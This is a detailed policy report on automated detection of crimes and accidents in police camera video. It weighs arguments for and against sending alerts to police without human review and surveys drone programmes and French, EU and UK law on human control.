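# Automated detection of crimes and accidents in police video, with and without human review

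## What automated event detection is, and where a person can be left out

Automated event detection is software that analyses live video and sends an alert when a defined event seems to be happening, such as a fight, a drawn gun, a fall on a station platform or a collision at a junction. The alert can arrive within seconds of the images that triggered it. Facial recognition, which identifies a particular person, is a separate function, and a city can have one without the other. The Seattle Police Department runs object recognition on its street cameras but does not use facial recognition, according to its page for residents, *Public Space Cameras (CCTV)*.

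People disagree about whether an alert should go to police before anyone has looked at the images behind it. An alert goes through several steps between the camera and the patrol car, and a police force can leave a person out at more than one of them, with rather different results depending on the step.

### Why anyone wanted software to watch

The computer scientist Shah (2018), in *Studying the Impact of Video Analytics*, told the US Justice Department that human monitoring could not keep up with the number of cameras, and that cameras often become useless when nobody monitors them. The department had paid for Shah's project, which built software to alert police in Orlando, Florida, to incidents as they occur.

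Hiring more watchers would have solved only part of the problem, because people's attention drifts to conversation or daydreaming when little changes on a screen for a long time. *Automated monitoring for security camera networks* (Chen, Surette and Shah, 2020) reports this finding from earlier psychological research.

Police still have too few people to watch their cameras. Barnett (2026), in *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center*, reports that Seattle's police can view more than 500 cameras live, and about 900 private ones on request. The Seattle Police Department counts 29 people with access to the main camera software, including four information-technology staff and two commanders. It tells residents that it lacks the resources to monitor live feeds around the clock, and that anyone who sees a crime should call 911 rather than assume staff are watching.

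### One alert, from camera to officer

Suppose two men knock a third to the ground outside a station at eleven at night, in view of a camera that sends video to detection software.

The camera supplies a time, a place and images of what is in its field of view. Parts of that view are sometimes blocked out. Seattle's technicians put permanent digital masks over the windows of homes, so anything that happens behind a mask is missing from every later stage.

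The software scores short stretches of video on how strongly they resemble a particular kind of event, or how unusual they are. In one method that Chen, Surette and Shah tested, the score runs from 0 to 1, and whoever runs the system picks the threshold at which a clip becomes an alert, partly to keep the number of alerts manageable for staff. An alert typically includes a label ("fight"), the camera's location, the time and a still or a clip. It doesn't include what the people involved were doing off camera a minute earlier, whether they know each other, or whether a bystander has already phoned for help. It may also omit the score, so a clip that barely cleared the threshold and one that cleared it easily can appear on screen with the same label.

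The human check takes place in the control room, where an operator, the person who watches feeds and handles alerts, can open the clip. The operator can rewind, switch to a neighbouring camera, listen to the police radio and see what calls have come in. They can then pass on much more detail than a label gives, such as that one man is down and not moving, two others are heading north and no weapon is in sight. If the three turn out to be drunk friends falling over each other, the operator can close the alert.

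Dispatchers decide how urgent an incident is and which car to send. They work from a computer-aided dispatch system, a running log of incidents and available units, and may not have seen any video. They pass on an address, a type of incident and a few words of description.

The officer gets those few words, though some forces try to send more. Chicago's police issued a phone to every employee so that staff can send photographs of suspects or clips from nearby cameras to officers on their way. But in Columbus, Georgia, staff limit what they say over the radio so that officers keep listening. Both examples come from the Criminal Justice Technology Testing and Evaluation Center's *Real-Time Crime Centers*, a guide for American police that the Justice Department supported. *Addressing Violence and Gun Crime in Tallahassee and Leon County, Florida*, by Stults, Brancale and colleagues (2026), found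 that some alerts from newly connected systems around Tallahassee at first lacked the detail needed to act on them, and staff had to change the format and add notifications to mobile devices.

An alert loses detail along this path, including how uncertain the detection was. An officer who hears "man with a gun" over the radio may be unable to tell whether a colleague saw a gun or software gave a high score to a shape. If nobody in the control room opened the clip, the officer is the first person to find out whether there is a gun, and has to do so at close range.

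### Real-time crime centres

In the United States, the control room is often a real-time crime centre, a unit usually inside a police department that combines camera feeds, emergency calls, number-plate readers, gunshot sensors and police databases, and passes findings to officers. The idea began in New York City in 2005. Estimates of how many centres exist depend on the definition. Their national association counts more than 300 agencies with one, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, counts over 150. The software that combines the feeds is spreading quickly. Just over 100 agencies used Fusus, a leading product, in 2024, and its owner, Axon, says the number has more than doubled since, according to NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026).

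Accounts from 2026 describe staff at these centres working mainly from calls for service rather than from alarms raised by software. Barnett, citing an audit that the Policing Project at New York University published in November, reports that most of the work in Seattle's centre consists of supporting officers who are already answering 911 calls. Analysts in the Tallahassee centre monitor calls for service, pick out those where they can help, and then search cameras and databases. Stults and colleagues counted 15,692 such assists in 2025, roughly 43 a day, by a staff of ten full-time analysts, two part-timers and three supervisors.

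Usually, a person phones, an analyst looks at the video, and the video adds detail to an incident that police already know about. Even live monitoring by people belongs to the better-staffed centres. The national association sorts centres into five levels, and creating a new call for service from live camera monitoring first appears at level 3, where it expects twelve line staff, four specialists and two supervisors. With automated event detection, the video comes first, and there may be no caller to explain what is happening.

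Much of the video software in these centres does not raise alerts. Seattle's object recognition, for example, helps investigators search footage for things like every moment when a blue pickup passed a camera. It can make mistakes. Officers told the auditors that a test search for a person in grey trousers and a grey shirt had returned a pigeon. An analyst can dismiss a wrong search result in a few seconds, but the same mistake would be much more serious in an alert sent straight to a patrol car.

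### Three ways to arrange the check

The arrangements differ in when a person first looks at the images.

- **Check first.** The alert goes to an operator, and nothing else happens until the operator has looked and decided.
- **Send, then cancel.** The alert goes to officers at once. An operator looks at the same time and can call them off.
- **No check.** Nobody looks until officers reach the scene or, where the software enforces a rule, until a penalty notice has gone out. In that case the first person to examine the evidence may be the one who has to pay.

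An unreviewed alert is one that reaches police, or sets off any other action, before a person has looked at the images. A system that sends alerts immediately and lets an operator cancel them afterwards also produces unreviewed alerts, but it leaves some time to correct them. Cancelling works nearly as well as checking first if the operator needs forty seconds to review the images and the police car needs six minutes to arrive, but it hardly works at all if the car is around the corner.

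In most police systems in use, a person checks a detection before police act on it. Full automation is mainly a proposal, though it is partly in use for certain sensors. The evidence comes from descriptions, since nobody seems to have counted how many centres use each arrangement, and some of the descriptions come from sources with a reason to stress the human role. The Anchorage Police Department's *Real Facts, Inside the Real Time Crime Center*, written to reassure residents, calls its centre "human-operated". NPR reports that Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told investors that the company's product was there "not to replace human judgment". Neither statement would be strong evidence alone, but the workflows in Seattle and Tallahassee support the same conclusion. So does the general model in the national guide, where cameras feed the centre, staff analyse what comes in (with video analytics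 among their tools), and staff then contact patrol.

The same guide describes an exception in which live alerts from plate readers and gunshot sensors can bypass the centre and go directly to patrol units. Staff also receive these alerts and can check nearby cameras while the car is on its way, which is close to sending a car and then cancelling it. The Criminal Justice Technology Testing and Evaluation Center does not describe video event alerts as going directly to patrol units, but a department that wanted to send fight or crash alerts this way would not need to create a new channel.

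The volume of alerts can also put pressure on crime centres to reduce human review. Security Magazine, a trade publication, describes centres that have poor ways of ranking alerts and receive "too many notifications for humans to handle alone". Such a centre can hire people, buy fewer sensors, or let software decide which alerts a person sees. The last option leaves people out at a different point, and less visibly, than sending alerts straight to patrol cars does.

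### Simple events and complex ones

How risky an unreviewed alert is depends a good deal on what the software is trying to recognise.

Some events are simple to detect, such as a person entering a closed zone like a railway track or a depot after hours. Someone draws the zone on the camera image and sets the hours, and the software then only has to find a person-shaped object inside the zone at one moment. Setting zones, hours and thresholds for each camera is called calibration, and much of a system's usefulness depends on it. An alert can be correct but useless, for example when the person in the depot is the night cleaner. A relevant alert is correct and also matters to the people on duty.

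Complex events have no such boundary. Robbery means taking something from a person by force or threat, but a bag passing from one man to another looks much the same in a robbery, a drug deal and a favour between brothers. The differences lie in what happened before, the relationship between the two men, and what each intends. Assault is hard to identify for the same reason, since two people grappling may be fighting or play-fighting, or one may be a guard restraining a shoplifter. In a collision, intent hardly matters, but the order of events does. Two cars standing bumper to bumper may have crashed or may be badly parked, and telling which requires footage of the preceding seconds.

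Chen, Surette and Shah tested their method on footage of real fights, car accidents and robberies. It beat two earlier methods, but it confused events that looked alike or involved similar motion, and would label a robbery as a burglary. The two crimes differ greatly in law and in the priority a dispatcher gives them, because a robbery has a victim present and a burglary may involve an empty building. The method also missed events that took up only a small part of the picture because the camera was far away.

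Guns are an awkward case for automated detection. The software only has to find an object, but the object is small, and people hold many dark things of about that size. The police response to a gun is also among the most dangerous. Barnett recounts that in 2025 a school's camera system misidentified a 16-year-old's bag of Doritos as a gun, and police swarmed and handcuffed the student.

### Counting the errors

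The alert about the crisps was a false alarm, which is an alert raised when the defined event did not happen. A missed event is a real event for which the software raised no alert. Missed events lower the detection rate, which is the share of real events for which the software raised an alert. False alarms lower precision, which is the share of alerts that correspond to a real event.

The figures below are invented. They are for 50 cameras over a 30-day month, with the video cut into one-minute clips and each fight contained in one clip.

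| | A fight took place | No fight took place |
|---|---|---|
| **Software raised an alert** | 40 | 160 |
| **Software raised no alert** | 10 | 2,159,790 |

There were 50 fights that month and the software caught 40, so the detection rate is 80 per cent. It raised 200 alerts and 40 were right, so precision is 20 per cent. A vendor could advertise the detection rate and leave out the precision. It could also advertise accuracy of more than 99.99 per cent, because the software was right about 2,159,830 of 2,160,000 clips, even though four out of five of its alerts were wrong. Fights are so rare that even a tiny error rate on ordinary clips produces more false alarms than there are fights.

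Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real events. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the month's false alarms from 160 to 30 but also cuts the number of fights detected from 40 to 20. Precision doubles to 40 per cent, while the detection rate halves to 40 per cent. Whether that is an improvement depends on the consequences of a false alarm, which differ with and without human review. At the original setting, an operator who checks alerts first opens about seven clips a day and dismisses most of them. Without that check, police respond to all 160 false alarms that month.

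The ten missed fights stay missed under all three arrangements, because an operator who checks alerts never sees the clips that didn't trigger one. Someone watching the live feed or a passer-by with a phone might catch them.

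## The case for sending alerts to police without a human check

The case for unreviewed alerts starts with the events that nobody sees. Most of its premises were in print by January 2019, when the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, published *Using Artificial Intelligence to Address Criminal Justice Needs* by Rigano, one of its senior computer scientists. Rigano wrote that video analysis was very labour-intensive and required a significant investment in people with subject expertise. He said those people made mistakes because there was too much material, phones and operating systems changed quickly, and there were too few specialists. He also wrote that artificial intelligence could overcome such errors and "function as experts", and that it had the potential to detect "complex events such as accidents and crimes", in progress or afterwards.

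The institute was paying for research into software that would describe a scene in words, such as a person drawing a pistol and firing into a shop window. Rigano expected the software to pick out events that police "should view to confirm and follow", and did not propose removing the human check. In the article, "without human intervention" refers to recognising people, cars and weapons in the Orlando project's video, not to sending officers. As evidence that software could match experts, Rigano cited preliminary results in which facial recognition algorithms from 2017 did about as well as human facial examiners who had 30 seconds to decide. Rigano cited no similar result for fights or crashes.

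Two of the Orlando researchers and a colleague were more critical of the people watching the screens. In *Enhancing camera surveillance using computer vision*, Idrees, Shah and Surette (2018) called the human monitor "a weak link" between camera and police response and wanted software to take over the watching, but they still left the decision to respond with a person. The case for sending alerts without review therefore needs a further argument, and there are at least four.

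### Nobody is watching most of the feeds

1. At any given moment, nobody is watching most live camera feeds.
2. If nobody is watching and nobody phones, police do not learn of an event in time to help.
3. Software can analyse every feed at once and will catch some of these events.
4. So the fair comparison for an unreviewed alert is usually with no alert at all.

Most camera feeds go unwatched, as Seattle's police tell residents. Idrees and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators rarely detected crimes that happened in plain view of a camera, because each operator had so many cameras to watch. They also point out that cameras stop deterring people unless someone turns up to deal with what they show. Nobody ever watches the vast majority of American police body-camera recordings either, according to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024). Rigano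 hoped that software would find crimes "that would otherwise go undetected".

The number of crimes that nobody reports varies by place. A fight in an underpass at four in the morning may go unreported, even though a dozen people might phone the police about the same fight outside a busy bar.

The argument makes a good case for automated detection but a weaker one for skipping the human check. Once software reduces 500 feeds to seven clips a day, a force that could never watch all its cameras may well have someone who can review the clips. The alternative to an unreviewed alert is no alert at all only when nobody is free to review the clips, or when alerts arrive faster than staff can open them.

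### Seconds matter

1. After a shooting, a crash or a fall onto a railway track, a short delay can make the outcome much worse.
2. A check adds delay, including the time an alert waits for a free operator.
3. In these events, the delay does more harm than the extra false alarms would.
4. So the alert should go out at once.

Companies that sell drones to police base much of their case on speed. Flock Safety, which also sells number-plate readers and gunshot sensors, says in a company announcement published by Firehouse, *Flock 911 Aerodome Prompts Drone Launches During 9-1-1 Calls* (2025), that several minutes can pass between a 911 call about an armed robbery and the moment responders hear of it, while suspects flee and victims' conditions worsen. Skydio, a drone maker, gives the example of Winston-Salem, North Carolina, where more than four minutes used to pass before a patrol officer began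 responding. A drone there now takes off within 10 seconds of the call and arrives within two minutes of launch. But the old delay came from handling the call, not from people reviewing images.

How much a human check delays a response depends on what police are sending. The average police response time rose from 51 minutes in 2019 to 146 minutes in 2023 in New Orleans, and from 18 to 33 minutes in New York City, according to *Drone as First Responder*, a guide from the Criminal Justice Technology Testing and Evaluation Center. In Brookhaven, Georgia, police drones took an average of 70 seconds to respond in 2024. If an operator needed 40 seconds to review a clip, the check would add less than half a per cent to the New Orleans response time and about 2 per cent to New York's, but 57 per cent to Brookhaven's. The city figures are averages across calls, and a car would presumably reach a shooting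 much sooner. Saving time is therefore a decent reason to skip the check when launching a drone, but usually not when sending a patrol car.

A system could send each alert immediately, and a person could then check it and cancel it if it was wrong. This would save as much time as having no check, so speed is a reason to send alerts before checking them, but not to drop the check.

### People tire and disagree

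1. Operators tire, and two of them can judge the same clip differently.
2. Software applies the same threshold to every clip at every hour.
3. A police force can measure and correct a consistent error more easily than an inconsistent one.
4. So software should decide which alerts go out.

Rigano wrote of comparing faces that "unlike humans, machines do not tire." Idrees and colleagues mention that critics have accused people who monitor cameras of voyeurism and profiling. Software would remove the voyeurism but not necessarily the profiling, because people choose and label its training examples.

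The most persuasive part of the case is that automated errors are easier to correct than human ones. If one camera produces false alarms every wet evening, the pattern will show up in the records and a technician can change the settings. When an operator makes mistakes on a bad night, there is much less information about what to fix.

This argument, however, treats watching live feeds and checking alerts as the same job. The research on flagging attention concerns people watching live feeds. A person checking an alert looks at one short clip that the software has already picked out, and people are often good at that. Idrees and colleagues give the example of telling a murderous assault from a vigorous, friendly hug. People do this quickly, but software needs examples to train on, and any one camera may record such an assault once in its lifetime. If the software can't distinguish the two,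 applying its threshold consistently won't help.

### Nobody is free to check

1. A check needs somebody on duty whenever an alert might arrive, day or night.
2. Many forces cannot recruit or pay for that.
3. If the rules demand a check anyway, those forces will do without detection or let alerts pile up unopened.
4. So the rules should let them send alerts directly.

American police forces are short of officers. In a survey of roughly 180 agencies, cited by CJTTEC, the number of sworn officers fell from 83,497 in January 2020 to 79,464 three years later. The small town of Dover, New Jersey, added weapons detection and other video analytics to its existing cameras for a similar reason. "We don't have the budget for constant law enforcement presence," its mayor says in Biometric Update's *New Jersey town deploys AI surveillance across municipal buildings*. Flock Safety reports that police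 agencies have told it they like the idea of a drone station that runs day and night but can't staff it with a pilot around the clock.

Keeping a reviewer available is harder than checking the alerts. In the previous section's hypothetical month, checking all 200 alerts at a minute each would take three hours and twenty minutes, but someone would have to be on call for all 720 hours. If police instead responded to every alert, and each of the 160 false alarms occupied a patrol car for 20 minutes, the false alarms would take up about 53 hours of patrol time.

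Skipping the check therefore saves staff if a force would otherwise have to create a new round-the-clock post, but leaves the force worse off if someone already on duty could review the clips. Existing staff can sometimes take on extra duties. Police in St. Joseph, Missouri, have trained their dispatchers to fly drones, according to Skydio. To address the lack of drone pilots, Flock Safety made an app that lets patrol officers launch and fly a drone from their phones, so a person still starts the flight.

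### Which step is automatic today

Most of the programmes that come closest to acting on unreviewed alerts use drones. In a "drone as first responder" programme, police keep drones at fixed sites such as rooftops and send them to emergencies, often ahead of officers. By February 2026, more than 1,000 American public safety agencies held the federal waivers needed to start one, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, though not all had done so. Sellers and police use the word "automatic" for several steps in these programmes.

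Often only the drone's flight is automatic. When a Flock camera spots a stolen car, an officer or dispatcher pushes a button and the drone flies there, as Axios' *A police drone might respond to your next 911 call* (2024) describes. Flock Safety sells private businesses a similar system, in which an operator launches the drone with one click after a camera or audio alert. According to International Business Times, New York's police announced drones that fly themselves to the coordinates of gunshot alerts and crimes in progress, where a police pilot gets involved once the drone arrives.

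In other systems, the software delivers the alert and a person decides how to respond. Skydio's software turns emergency calls, gunshot alerts and plate-reader hits into markers on a pilot's screen. Los Angeles police receive more than 9,000 markers a day on average, and an authorised pilot evaluates the event before launching. Skydio also advertises that alerts from ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire, can "automatically trigger" a drone response, but in the company's account of Omaha, which uses the same sensors, the pilot launches the drone from the alert. The Boston Police Department (2026) promises a launch within seconds of a 911 call or ShotSpotter activation, and its own certified pilots operate the drones. Motorola Solutions offers software that picks out phrases such as "heart attack" in 911 calls to help dispatchers decide whether to send a drone.

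A few systems launch drones automatically. Police in Miami Beach are testing a feature in which an officer's body camera broadcasts its location when the officer requests backup, and a drone takes off and flies there without a pilot's input. CJTTEC also describes software from Aerodome, now part of Flock Safety, that can determine whether a 911 call warrants a drone and then launch the nearest one. The guide calls dispatch without human involvement the next evolution of these programmes. In both examples, however, a person raises the alarm by requesting backup or calling 911, so the launch doesn't depend on software recognising a fight or a fall on video.

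For two years, police in New Orleans received real-time alerts directly from a private camera network about the whereabouts of people on wanted lists, according to a 2025 Marshall Project article that KTVZ republished. The software matched faces, but a camera network could send officers alerts about fights in the same way.

### The version that is easiest to defend

A more modest proposal would allow unreviewed alerts only for events that software can define clearly from the images, and only where the first response does little harm if the alert is wrong. A person on a closed railway track would qualify if the alert went to station staff or triggered a recorded warning. A stationary car in a motorway lane might also qualify. A gun would not qualify, however well the software recognised guns, because a false alert can end the way the one about the crisps did.

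Drones fit this proposal fairly well, because a person can look at the drone's video before any officer arrives. CJTTEC notes that the video can show whether someone reported as armed is actually holding a phone or a lighter. Police in Chula Vista, California, estimated that live video from 1,000 drone deployments had confirmed that no patrol was needed. In the Federal Aviation Administration's *Drone Debrief*, police claim to clear about a quarter of 911 calls with drones alone.

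EFF disputes that such flights do little harm. Even a drone sent on a false alarm intrudes on the people below, as it can film back gardens and through windows without anyone noticing. In Chula Vista, drones have often gone to low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music.

### What must be true for the case to hold

Suppose for simplicity that operators judge clips correctly and that their time costs nothing. Let *p* be the precision of the alerts, *B* the benefit of reaching a real event sooner by the length of a check, and *H* the harm done by responding to a false alarm. Sending alerts directly is then better than checking first when

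*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

The seconds saved at a real event must be worth more than four times the harm of a false alarm if precision is 20 per cent, but only more than one-nineteenth of that harm if precision is 95 per cent. If nobody is available to check alerts, *B* becomes the whole benefit of responding to an event that police would otherwise have missed, and the condition is much easier to meet.

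A force making this case therefore needs to know what share of the alerts from its own cameras are correct for each kind of event. In 2018 Idrees and colleagues reported that action recognition was more than 90 per cent accurate on easy test videos but around 60 per cent accurate on difficult ones, and they expected numerous false hits at the lower level. Newer software may do far better, but a force would have to show this in difficult conditions, such as on a wet street at night.

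It would also have to show that alerts arrive before phone calls, which it could test by comparing their arrival times. Dispatchers would have to tell officers when nobody has looked at the images, because misplaced confidence in an alert raises *H*. If most alerts turn out to be wrong, officers may respond more slowly to all of them, which would also reduce *B*.

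## The case for a human check, and the laws that require one

The opposing position is that software may flag an event, but a person must decide how to respond. People who hold this view can accept that operators get tired and that most feeds go unwatched, and still want someone to watch the clip before police send a patrol car.

### Why a person should decide

Some of what police need to know is not in the video. Suppose two plain-clothes officers are holding a suspect at gunpoint in a car park. A gun alert would be correct, because there is a gun, but sending a car to stop an armed criminal would be a mistake. No improvement in recognition would prevent that mistake, since better software would only give the same alert a higher score. An operator listening to the police radio would know that the gun is an officer's. The example only supports a check by someone who has the radio, the calls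 and the neighbouring cameras, because an operator with only the clip would probably send the car too.

Police responses can also injure people, and an injury can't be undone. Even with a precision of 95 per cent, a gun detector that raised 1,000 alerts a year would send police out 50 times for a gun that wasn't there. An operator who opens the clip can also change the response, whether the alert is correct or false. The operator might send an ambulance for a man lying in a doorway, or two officers on foot where police would have sent six in cars on the label alone. The comparison at the end of the previous section left out this benefit because it treated the check as a yes-or-no filter.

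Somebody should also have to answer for the decision on each alert. An operator can explain afterwards that a man dropped his bag and ran at a woman, and a supervisor or a court can ask whether that was reason enough to act. A log can show only that the clip scored 0.83 against a threshold of 0.8. However, people are responsible for a decision only if they could have refused. An operator who has ten seconds per clip and a manager who queries every dismissal is only nominally responsible, which weakens this argument for human review.

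Supporters of unreviewed alerts reply, reasonably, that a person still decides, because the officer who arrives checks the alert, though more slowly. Both sides then agree that a person must decide, but disagree about whether that must happen before an officer is sent. The laws are least clear on this point.

### What French law allows

France has written human control into law in unusual detail. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023, passed for the Paris Olympics, allowed a trial of detection software on live images from street cameras and drones around large sporting, recreational and cultural events. The trial was due to end on 31 March 2025. The bill that the Assemblée nationale (2023), the lower house of parliament, debated that March limited the software to detecting and reporting, in real time, predetermined events that might present or reveal a risk of terrorism or serious harm to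 people. The bill covered the venues and their surroundings, public transport, and the roads leading there.

Parliament left the list of events to the government, whose decree of 28 August 2023 names eight:

- an abandoned object
- a weapon, present or in use
- a person or vehicle going against the normal direction of traffic
- a person or vehicle in a prohibited or sensitive zone
- a person on the ground after a fall
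- a crowd movement
- too many people in one place
- the start of a fire

Fights, robberies and collisions are not on the list. Nearly everything that is on it can be seen in the images without guessing at anyone's intentions. The French safeguards therefore apply to a fairly modest use of the technology, and a country that copied them for robbery alerts would be relying on them much more heavily.

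Article 10 also bars the software from using biometric data or facial recognition, and bars anyone from connecting it automatically to other files of personal data. The software's only output is an attention signal (*signalement d'attention*), which names the event. The signal can't by itself justify any individual decision or prosecution, and the people running the software must always control it. The Conseil d'État, which advises the government on draft laws, called the principle behind this "human primacy". An Assemblée nationale amendment copied these safeguards into another bill, and its sponsors quoted the Conseil's advice that such software should run only under constant human supervision.

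A prefect, the state's representative in a département, also had to authorise each use for up to a month and give reasons. Agents who received the alerts needed training and individual authorisation. The state had to make sure the software kept automatic logs and that somebody could interrupt it at any time.

These rules may not stop a force from sending attention signals straight to patrol officers' phones. The ban on individual decisions probably wouldn't, because in French administrative law an individual decision is an act addressed to a particular person, such as a refusal of a permit or a ban from a stadium, and sending a patrol car to a station entrance isn't addressed to anyone. The requirement of permanent control is more likely to, but it could mean either that someone looks at every alert before anything happens or that someone supervises the system and can switch it off. The term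 "attention signal" supports the stricter reading, since it implies that someone notices the signal and then decides what to do. So does the rule that recipients be trained and authorised, though a force could train its patrol officers. Article 10 doesn't explicitly require a person to open the clip before a car leaves.

The clear prohibitions apply to later decisions. Police can't fine or charge someone, or ban them from a venue, solely because the software raised an alert.

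### Why the Constitutional Council accepted it

France's Constitutional Council, which can review a law before it takes effect, upheld article 10 with reservations, according to its press release, *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023). Under a reservation, a provision is constitutional only if officials apply it as the Council has set out.

The Council reasoned that the law needed particular safeguards for privacy because systematic automated analysis greatly increases the number and precision of the facts that someone can extract from camera images, even though it does not change how cameras collect them. It found these safeguards in the narrow purpose, the prefect's reasoned authorisation, the ban on biometrics and on links to other files, and the limit on what an alert could justify. It also noted that Parliament had kept the development, use and later changes of the software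 under human control. Its main reservation on article 10 was that a prefect had to end an authorisation as soon as the conditions for it no longer held, whereas the law had only said that the prefect could.

An earlier Council decision, from June 2018, probably helps explain why the human role mattered. It allowed public authorities to make some individual decisions by algorithm alone, provided that the authority could explain to the person concerned, in detail and in intelligible form, how the algorithm had worked. It ruled out relying solely on algorithms that revise their own rules without the authority's control and validation. Modern video software learns from examples, and it is hard to explain in detail why one clip scored above the threshold and another below it. Parliament avoided that difficulty by confining the software to attention signals, so that it made no decisions the authority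 would have to explain.

The Council approved the safeguards as a package and did not rule that the constitution requires a human check of every alert. But a government that wanted to drop human control could not rely on the 2023 decision, and would have to persuade the Council that other safeguards made up for the loss.

### What the 2026 law changed

The trial has run past several end dates. Parliament first tried to extend it through a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck down the extension in April 2025 because it had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill. Its objection concerned parliamentary procedure and did not address the safeguards. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital-rights group that opposes the technology, cited that ruling in a submission to the Council on another law. A law on the 2030 Winter Olympics then revived the trial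 until 2027.

The next extension came in RIPOST, a broad public-order law that also covers fireworks, illegal raves and street racing. The extension dropped out of the bill in the lower house, but a government amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, restored it. A joint committee of both houses settled the wording in July 2026, and deputies adopted the final text on 21 July, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026).

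Under the joint committee's version, the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026), the trial runs until 31 December 2030 and reaches well beyond events. It adds buildings and places open to the public that are particularly at risk, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances, along with their surroundings. The interior minister draws up the list. How long a prefect can authorise the software depends on the place:

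| Where the cameras are | Longest authorisation |
|---|---|
| Events, and the transport and roads serving them | One month, renewable |
| Listed sites at risk because of exceptional circumstances | The expected length of those circumstances, up to three months, renewable |
| Listed sites permanently at risk | As long as the site's ordinary camera authorisation |
| Drones | As long as the drone's own authorisation |

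The line about permanent risk matters more than the three-month limit, which has received most of the attention. Ordinary camera authorisations in France last up to five years, so a large railway station could in principle run detection software until the trial ends. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), written after the law had passed, mentions only the three-month period and objects that unlimited renewals could make even those authorisations nearly permanent. It also notes that prefects have already found a sufficient risk at Taylor Swift concerts and Paris Saint-Germain matches.

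The wording on who receives alerts has also become vaguer. The 2023 law listed the national police and gendarmerie, fire and rescue services, municipal police, and the internal security services of the national railway and the Paris transport operator. The joint committee's text refers only to "the competent security services".

Parliament expanded where and for how long the software can run, but did not change its role. The changes leave intact the paragraph on the attention signal, the ban on facial recognition and the requirement of human control. Human control may still become harder to maintain, because a force can assign its best operators to review alerts for a weekend at a stadium, but at a station the same people would have to review them every night for years.

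On 14 August 2026, in decision 2026-915 DC, the Constitutional Council upheld most of RIPOST and struck down several provisions, as RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported. The video extension remains in the law as article 50, according to La Quadrature du Net. It does not cover shops, because the joint committee rejected an amendment that would have legalised software for analysing customers' movements in supermarkets.

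The joint committee's text for RIPOST also contains an alert that needs no human check. It provides for a five-year trial of cameras on the road operators' vehicles that protect crews working on motorways. Software may analyse only the path and speed of approaching vehicles, to warn road users and workers of danger. A person would have no time to review the warning, since a car at 130 kilometres an hour covers 36 metres every second. A false alarm makes a worker jump behind a barrier unnecessarily. Most supporters of a human check could readily accept this alert, because their reasons concern what police might do to someone, and it involves no police action.

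### The European rule on automated decisions

Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which governs how police handle personal data, applies across the Union. Member states had to put it into national law by May 2018. It prohibits a decision when all of the following hold:

1. The decision is based solely on automated processing.
2. It has an adverse legal effect on the person concerned, or significantly affects them.
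3. No EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene.

So the directive lets a parliament authorise fully automated policing if it also gives people a way to obtain human intervention. That remedy works tolerably well for a fine, which comes with a letter and a deadline for objecting. It is of little use to someone whom officers have stopped on the street because of an alert, since the stop has already happened by the time the person can ask for human intervention.

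EU law explicitly requires a human check of automated matches in air passenger data. Airlines send the data to national units, which compare it automatically with databases and risk criteria. Under the directive on those records, staff must review each match individually, "by non-automated means", before authorities take any action that would harm the passenger. In *Ligue des droits humains* (June 2022), the EU's Court of Justice noted that staff had rejected at least five out of every six matches on average in 2018 and 2019. The court treated the review as essential and told member states to give reviewers clear and precise criteria. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, by contrast, does not specify that a person must check before police act, and whether it applies at all depends on what counts as a decision.

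### Whether the AI Act applies, and when

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports without checking it properly. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

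Article 14 does not require anyone to look at each alert before police respond. Its closest rule applies only to biometric identification, not to event detection, and requires at least two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police from that rule if they consider it disproportionate.

Whether event detection is high-risk under the Act may depend on what the software infers. The Act lists high-risk uses in an annex, where the heading on biometrics covers remote identification, sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and recognising emotions. Software that finds a person lying on a platform does none of these. But the Act defines emotion recognition to include inferring *intentions* from biometric data, which can be physical or behavioural. A product that detects a punch should still fall outside that definition, because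 the Act's preamble exempts the mere detection of obvious gestures and movements. A product sold as recognising aggression before anyone throws a punch might well fall within it.

The heading on law enforcement doesn't obviously cover an alert that somebody has entered a tunnel, either. It covers uses such as lie detection, assessing whether evidence is reliable, and predicting that a particular person will offend.

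The most likely route to a high-risk classification is the heading on essential services, which includes systems that sort emergency calls and systems "to be used to dispatch" police, fire or medical responders or to set their priority. An alert that automatically sends a patrol car fits that wording closely, while one that an operator reviews first fits less well. The maker of a reviewed system could also invoke an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk and only perform a preparatory task before a human assessment, unless the software profiles individuals. On this reading, event detection without biometrics is probably high-risk when it dispatches police without review, and quite possibly not when a person decides.

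This gives companies an incentive to argue that their products fall outside the high-risk rules because an operator makes the decision. If that argument succeeds, the products are also exempt from the design requirements meant to help the operator decide well. The French law is better on this point because its requirements on logs, training and interruption apply to every system in the trial.

The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for the uses listed in the annex, but the Digital Omnibus amendments, adopted in 2026, moved it to 2 December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities that are already on the market by then have until 2 August 2030. The Act's bans, including the one on most live facial recognition by police in public places, have applied since February 2025 but don't cover this kind of event detection. In December 2026,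 the relevant rules for a European police force that wants to send unreviewed alerts are therefore article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive and its own national law.

### Britain allows more and checks afterwards

The United Kingdom inherited the European rule and has since relaxed it. Until February 2026, British police could not take a significant decision solely by automated means unless a law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now generally allows such decisions, provided that police tell the person affected and let them comment on the decision, contest it and obtain human intervention. The old prohibition still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as biometrics that identify someone or information about race or health.

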